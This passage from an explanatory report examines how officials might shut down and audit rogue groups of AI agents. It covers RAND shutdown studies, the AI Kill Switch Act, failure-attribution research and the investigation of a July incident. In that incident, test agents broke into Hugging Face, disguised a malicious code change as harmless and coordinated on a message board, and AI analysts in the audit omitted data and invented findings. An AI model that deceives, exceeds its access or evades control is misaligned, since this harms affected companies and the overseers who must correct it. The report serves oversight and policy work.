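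One way to shut down a dispersed group of agents would be to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, so a data centre might survive while the electricity grid around it failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for an attack.

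Another option is to shut down the internet, which has few central points of control. Twelve organisations run the main servers for the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would work for about a day after those servers were shut down. The companies that carry most long-distance traffic are harder to control, because many are outside the United States. Physically cutting every connection would be impossible, because there are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. But disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. The agents would still be running, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet.

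The remaining measure is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the agents need or to find and delete them. Vermeer considers this more targeted but speculative, since people might lose control of those programs too.

The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre. Vermeer thinks these would probably be better whenever officials can identify specific targets. His pessimism therefore applies to cases where they can't, and has little bearing on a group like the one in July, which depended on one company's models.

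RAND also ran an exercise on rogue agents four times in 2025, with 50 participants, about a third of them current or former US officials. Participants played senior advisers to the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). At first they didn't know who was responsible, but a week later in the story they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

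The response participants favoured depended on whom they blamed. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war, but an attack by rogue agents would have required rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They could agree on some steps without knowing the culprit, such as isolating data centres the attacker might have entered and better defending critical infrastructure.

In every run of the exercise, participants wanted to shut down particular systems rather than everything, and they thought the US government was poorly equipped to do so. The government would need a list of the systems in use and help from the companies that make and run them, including foreign ones. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into robots and similar machines. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread, but in the scenario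 they were given, the agents were already everywhere. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would need to know than of how likely such a crisis is.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. These include a loss of control, interference with an instruction to shut down, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage.

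After such an incident, the department could order a company to take action in proportion to the danger. The company could appeal, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A company that defied it could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill would cover, one earning $500 million a year from its model. For a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its model, the fine would be less than a day's revenue, although the government could also take the company to court.

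The bill applies to systems that needed more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and that a company offers to others. It would therefore strengthen the control that works best on closed models. Someone who downloaded a model and ran it only for their own agents wouldn't be covered. The department would have to consider how developers release their models when it updates the definitions each year, but a wider definition wouldn't give a developer any control over copies on other people's machines.

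The bill's wording leaves doubt about whether it would have covered the July incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The July agents were taking a test, and most ran on an unreleased model. But a lawyer could argue that some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, and that an intrusion into another company is no longer part of a test.

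The draft of the bill is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face made its intrusion public, although Broadband Breakfast presents that intrusion as the breach behind the bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

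### What it costs to stop useful agents

The more work agents do, the more disruptive it is to stop them. After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company reports "significant cost and delays" to its research. A hospital or power company that relied on agents could face much worse than a delay if they were stopped. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted estimates of such side effects before choosing emergency measures, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

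A provider could stop a dangerous group of agents by switching off its model for everyone, but that would also stop every customer's useful agents. Stopping only suspicious agents would spare most of the useful ones, but some would still be stopped by mistake. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 agents, of which ten are dangerous, and its monitor flags 90% of the dangerous agents and 0.1% of the rest. If staff stopped every flagged agent, they would stop nine dangerous agents and about 100 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless agents for each dangerous one.

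The harm from a false alarm depends on how the agent stops. A pause that keeps the agent's memory and files may delay work by an hour, while ending the agent can waste a day's work. Stopping halfway through a job can also cause problems. If the hotel company's purchasing agent stopped just after paying the $4,000 deposit, the supplier would have the money and the hotel might have no confirmed order.

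The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider milder steps before a full shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work to a backup system or an earlier version. An earlier version won't help if it has the same fault, and a backup has to be ready before the emergency. A company with a backup ready can stop its agents without halting their work, even while it is still unsure whether anything is wrong.

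## Why a group of agents is hard to audit

After a group of agents has stopped, someone has to find out what it did, if only to repair the damage and prevent a repeat. An auditor must establish what happened, which agent caused it, who authorised it, and whether the record is complete. A bank statement may show what happened but not which agent caused it. One missing transcript can change all of the first three findings.

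### Five reasonable transcripts

Suppose the hotel company gives its lamp order to five of its own agents. The manager wants 500 lamps for no more than $20,000, but no supplier has 500 in stock.

| Agent | What it does | Why its transcript looks reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Splits the order between two buyers and tells both that the limit is $20,000 | It repeated the manager's limit accurately |
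| Buyer A | Orders 300 lamps at $38 each, for $11,400 | The order is well under $20,000 |
| Buyer B | Orders 200 lamps at $46 each, for $9,200 | The order is well under $20,000 |
| Approver | Compares each order with the limit and approves both | Neither order exceeds $20,000 |
| Payer | Pays both suppliers | Both orders have an approval |

The company has spent $20,600, which is $600 too much. No agent lied, disobeyed an instruction or got a sum wrong. An auditor who checks the transcripts one at a time will find nothing wrong, because the overspend appears only when someone adds the two orders together.

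The cause of the overspend is harder to identify, because any of three agents could have prevented it. The planner could have given each buyer a share of the budget, and either the approver or the payer could have kept a running total. It is also unclear who authorised the spending, since the manager allowed $20,000 and the approver's two approvals add up to more. If the company had lost every record of Buyer B's order, the remaining transcripts would show 300 lamps bought for $11,400 and no overspend.

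A real group would probably be messier, because hand-offs can distort what agents tell each other, as they did in the simulated repair company.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Researchers have tried to automate the search for a cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, start with a failed run and imagine correcting one agent's action at one step, then letting the rest of the run follow from the correction. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Agent i's action at step t is a decisive error if

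Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with agent i corrected at step t) = 0.

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. In the lamp order, that makes the planner responsible.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the cause as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If the hotel company could cancel an order until it paid, and the suppliers gave no refunds, the overspend became inevitable only when the payer sent the second payment. Two auditors who define the cause differently could therefore agree on every fact and still name different agents.

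Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, labelling which agent caused each failure and at which step. Each was unsure of 15–30% of their labels, and they discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. The best automatic methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

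Newer methods follow information through the run instead of having a model judge the whole transcript at once. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to mark where errors enter, spread or get corrected, and looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. The model then judges which of up to four suspect steps, if done correctly, would have made the run succeed. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, following hand-offs and details that recur, such as a number. It gives the model the linked steps in detail and only an outline of the rest.

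| Study | Runs tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | Who&When | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | 1,140 longer runs, averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Liao and colleagues' figures combine results from both parts of the dataset. Their model did almost as well as Sonnet 5.5 without being given the correct answers to the tasks, which Luo and colleagues supplied for Who&When. On the longer runs, Luo and colleagues' method came within five steps of the labelled error only 36% of the time.

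When a group of agents fails, identifying the agent responsible is much easier than identifying the step where it went wrong, because a run has far fewer agents than steps. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent 59.8% of the time and the right step 6.9% of the time, in runs averaging 5.7 agents. It often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. Lone agents are easier to audit. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its test on one large benchmark because existing methods already got nearly all of them right.

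Scores also depend heavily on where the failures come from. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on labelled failures. It found the faulty step 90.9% of the time when researchers had inserted the errors, but only 27.1% of the time on natural failures from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. It still found 86.8% of the inserted errors with the content words hidden, so it may partly recognise the way researchers insert errors. On the same natural benchmark, *ReCast* (2026) reached 35.7% and 27.0% for the two agent systems it tested.

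Duan and colleagues also tested their classifier on agent software it hadn't seen in training. Across all runs, it found 49.0% of the steps, while a rule that always named the last step found 49.4%. The classifier did much better than that rule when each type of software counted equally.

For many failures, it may be a mistake to look for a single step that caused them. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by individual agents that served simulated customers. Only 66 (11%) had a step that made success impossible. In the rest, the agent could still have succeeded when it gave up, so the step labelled as the failure is where it gave up, usually near the end. Always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time on their data, but little better than chance on the failures that replay could confirm.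 The lamp overspend is partly this kind of failure, because nobody added up the orders and no transcript contains a step where an agent decided not to.

These tools are more useful for choosing what a person should read first. On 126 natural failures, Duan and colleagues' classifier ranked the labelled step among its top three candidates 78% of the time. But the runs averaged fewer than nine steps, so three steps picked at random would have included it 35% of the time.

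### What it took to audit the July agents

The investigation of the July incident involved far more text than any of these tests. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 32 years to read them. The investigators had six days on site. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in model credits that OpenAI provided free.

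One of these AI analysts left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, which often didn't highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could but had to take much of the analysis on trust. They believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

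The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. One July agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst that reported this didn't make clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. An auditor asking who authorised the change should give that approval no weight, since those agents had no authority over Hugging Face's code.

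Some of the July agents had themselves run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators didn't notice the analysts lying, but they couldn't rule it out. Using another developer's model would have reduced this worry, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues used the message board to check how much activity was missing from the transcripts they had been given. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

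For the third visit, OpenAI searched for the board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six to a likely agent, but couldn't trace the remaining one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it because some ended early or lost material when a test environment restarted. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action might be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

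The test starts from messages on the main board, so it provides little evidence about activity that left no message there. The missing tenth could also matter disproportionately if it contains a decision that shaped what followed. Agents can alter records too, so even a complete set of transcripts may contain false entries.

The larger set filled gaps and changed the investigators' account of the group. "PHASEONE" was the name of the agent that started the board and of the successor that coordinated much of the work, but until the third visit the investigators thought it was a stage of some project. Had they stopped after the second visit, they might have described the group without identifying its main coordinator.

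The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them. The typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Such errors can reverse the apparent order of two events and make an effect look like the cause.

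OpenAI also limited what the investigators could publish. Their private report had over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but the public one could include only 30 and had to paraphrase others. OpenAI withheld some details of the model's training and the agents' budgets as trade secrets. Wijk and colleagues say that no unmarked redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, but readers can't verify this. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could only ask for data.

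### When several companies hold the records

OpenAI ran all the July agents and cooperated with the investigators. An audit of agents from several companies would need each company's cooperation.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, sort groups of agents by how much common governance they have:

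- One organisation governs every agent.
- Several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules.
- Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

They warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The hotel company could fix its five-agent problem alone by making the approver keep a running total. But if two outside purchasing services ran the buyers, neither would see an overspend, and the hotel company would need the terms of both orders to detect one.

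Merging the companies' records can put events in the wrong order if their clocks disagree. Suppose the hotel company approves an order at 14:00:00 and the supplier accepts it a minute later, but the supplier's clock is 90 seconds slow. The supplier's log shows the acceptance at 13:59:30, so in the merged record the supplier seems to have accepted the order before the hotel company approved it.

The companies may also record the same purchase under different numbers. The hotel company may use a task number, the supplier an order number and the payment company a transaction number. An auditor can try to match the records by amount and date, but would have to guess if the hotel company placed two identical orders on one day.

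Even a company willing to share its records may not be free to share all of them. The purchasing agent's transcript could contain guests' names, and the supplier's could contain the lowest price it would have accepted. Agent protocols such as A2A hide each agent's internal workings from the others, which protects these secrets but leaves an auditor with only the messages the agents exchanged.

### What would help, and what the law requires

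Linking the records would help most in establishing what happened. Each job would have a number that travels with every request, and every company would log it. Ordinary web services can already do this with a standard called Trace Context. For stock markets, the US Securities and Exchange Commission went further after the Flash Crash of 2010 and required a Consolidated Audit Trail, which lets regulators follow an order from one firm to the next. Brokers must generally keep their computer clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time.

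However, agents bargain in ordinary text rather than in a fixed format like that of a share order, so a link between two records wouldn't show whether the agents had understood each other. The link would also break if agents passed work through a file or message board without including the number, as they probably would on an improvised board like the one in July.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk systems, including many used for hiring or lending, to log events automatically. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs under their own control for at least six months, but the Act doesn't oblige them to obtain or link another company's records. Buying lamps isn't a high-risk use, so these duties wouldn't apply to it. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them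 by up to 16 months for uses such as hiring and lending. EU privacy law also limits how long companies may keep personal data, which transcripts often contain.

An identifier for each agent would show whose agent made a request but not whether anyone had approved it. It could also mislead an auditor if an agent used someone else's credential. The July agents found working credentials for several Hugging Face accounts, so a log that recorded only the account would have pointed to the account's owner. Two copies of an agent might also use the same identifier while doing different things. The AI Act generally requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't require an identifier for each agent.

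A registry would let an auditor look up an unfamiliar agent's owner. The AI Act requires suppliers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, but an entry describes a system, not each running copy. Even if OpenAI had registered both models in the July incident, about 1,200 agents would have shared two entries. Registering every copy would be a huge task because a single project can start hundreds of agents in a day. People who run open-weight models in secret would be unlikely to register them.

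Incident reporting could bring together evidence that no single company has. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must report a serious incident, such as a death or major damage to property, usually within 15 days of learning about it. The AI Kill Switch Act would set the same limit in the United States if it became law. Such a deadline starts only when someone notices the incident, and OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' part in the July intrusion. Small losses can also go unreported. If the same fault made 1,000 hotels overspend by $600 each, the total would be $600,000, but no hotel would have a serious incident to report.

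Naming a responsible person addresses the question of authority more directly. The AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Courts can also hold a company responsible without tracing the fault to a particular agent or step. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer for wrong advice from the airline's chatbot and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

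Such rules give an injured customer someone to claim against, but they don't explain the failure. A named person may also be blamed for a failure they had no practical way to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". To prevent the lamp overspend, the hotel manager would have needed to see the combined total before the second payment and be able to block that payment. If outside services had placed the orders, the manager might have seen only their separate invoices, after both orders had gone through.
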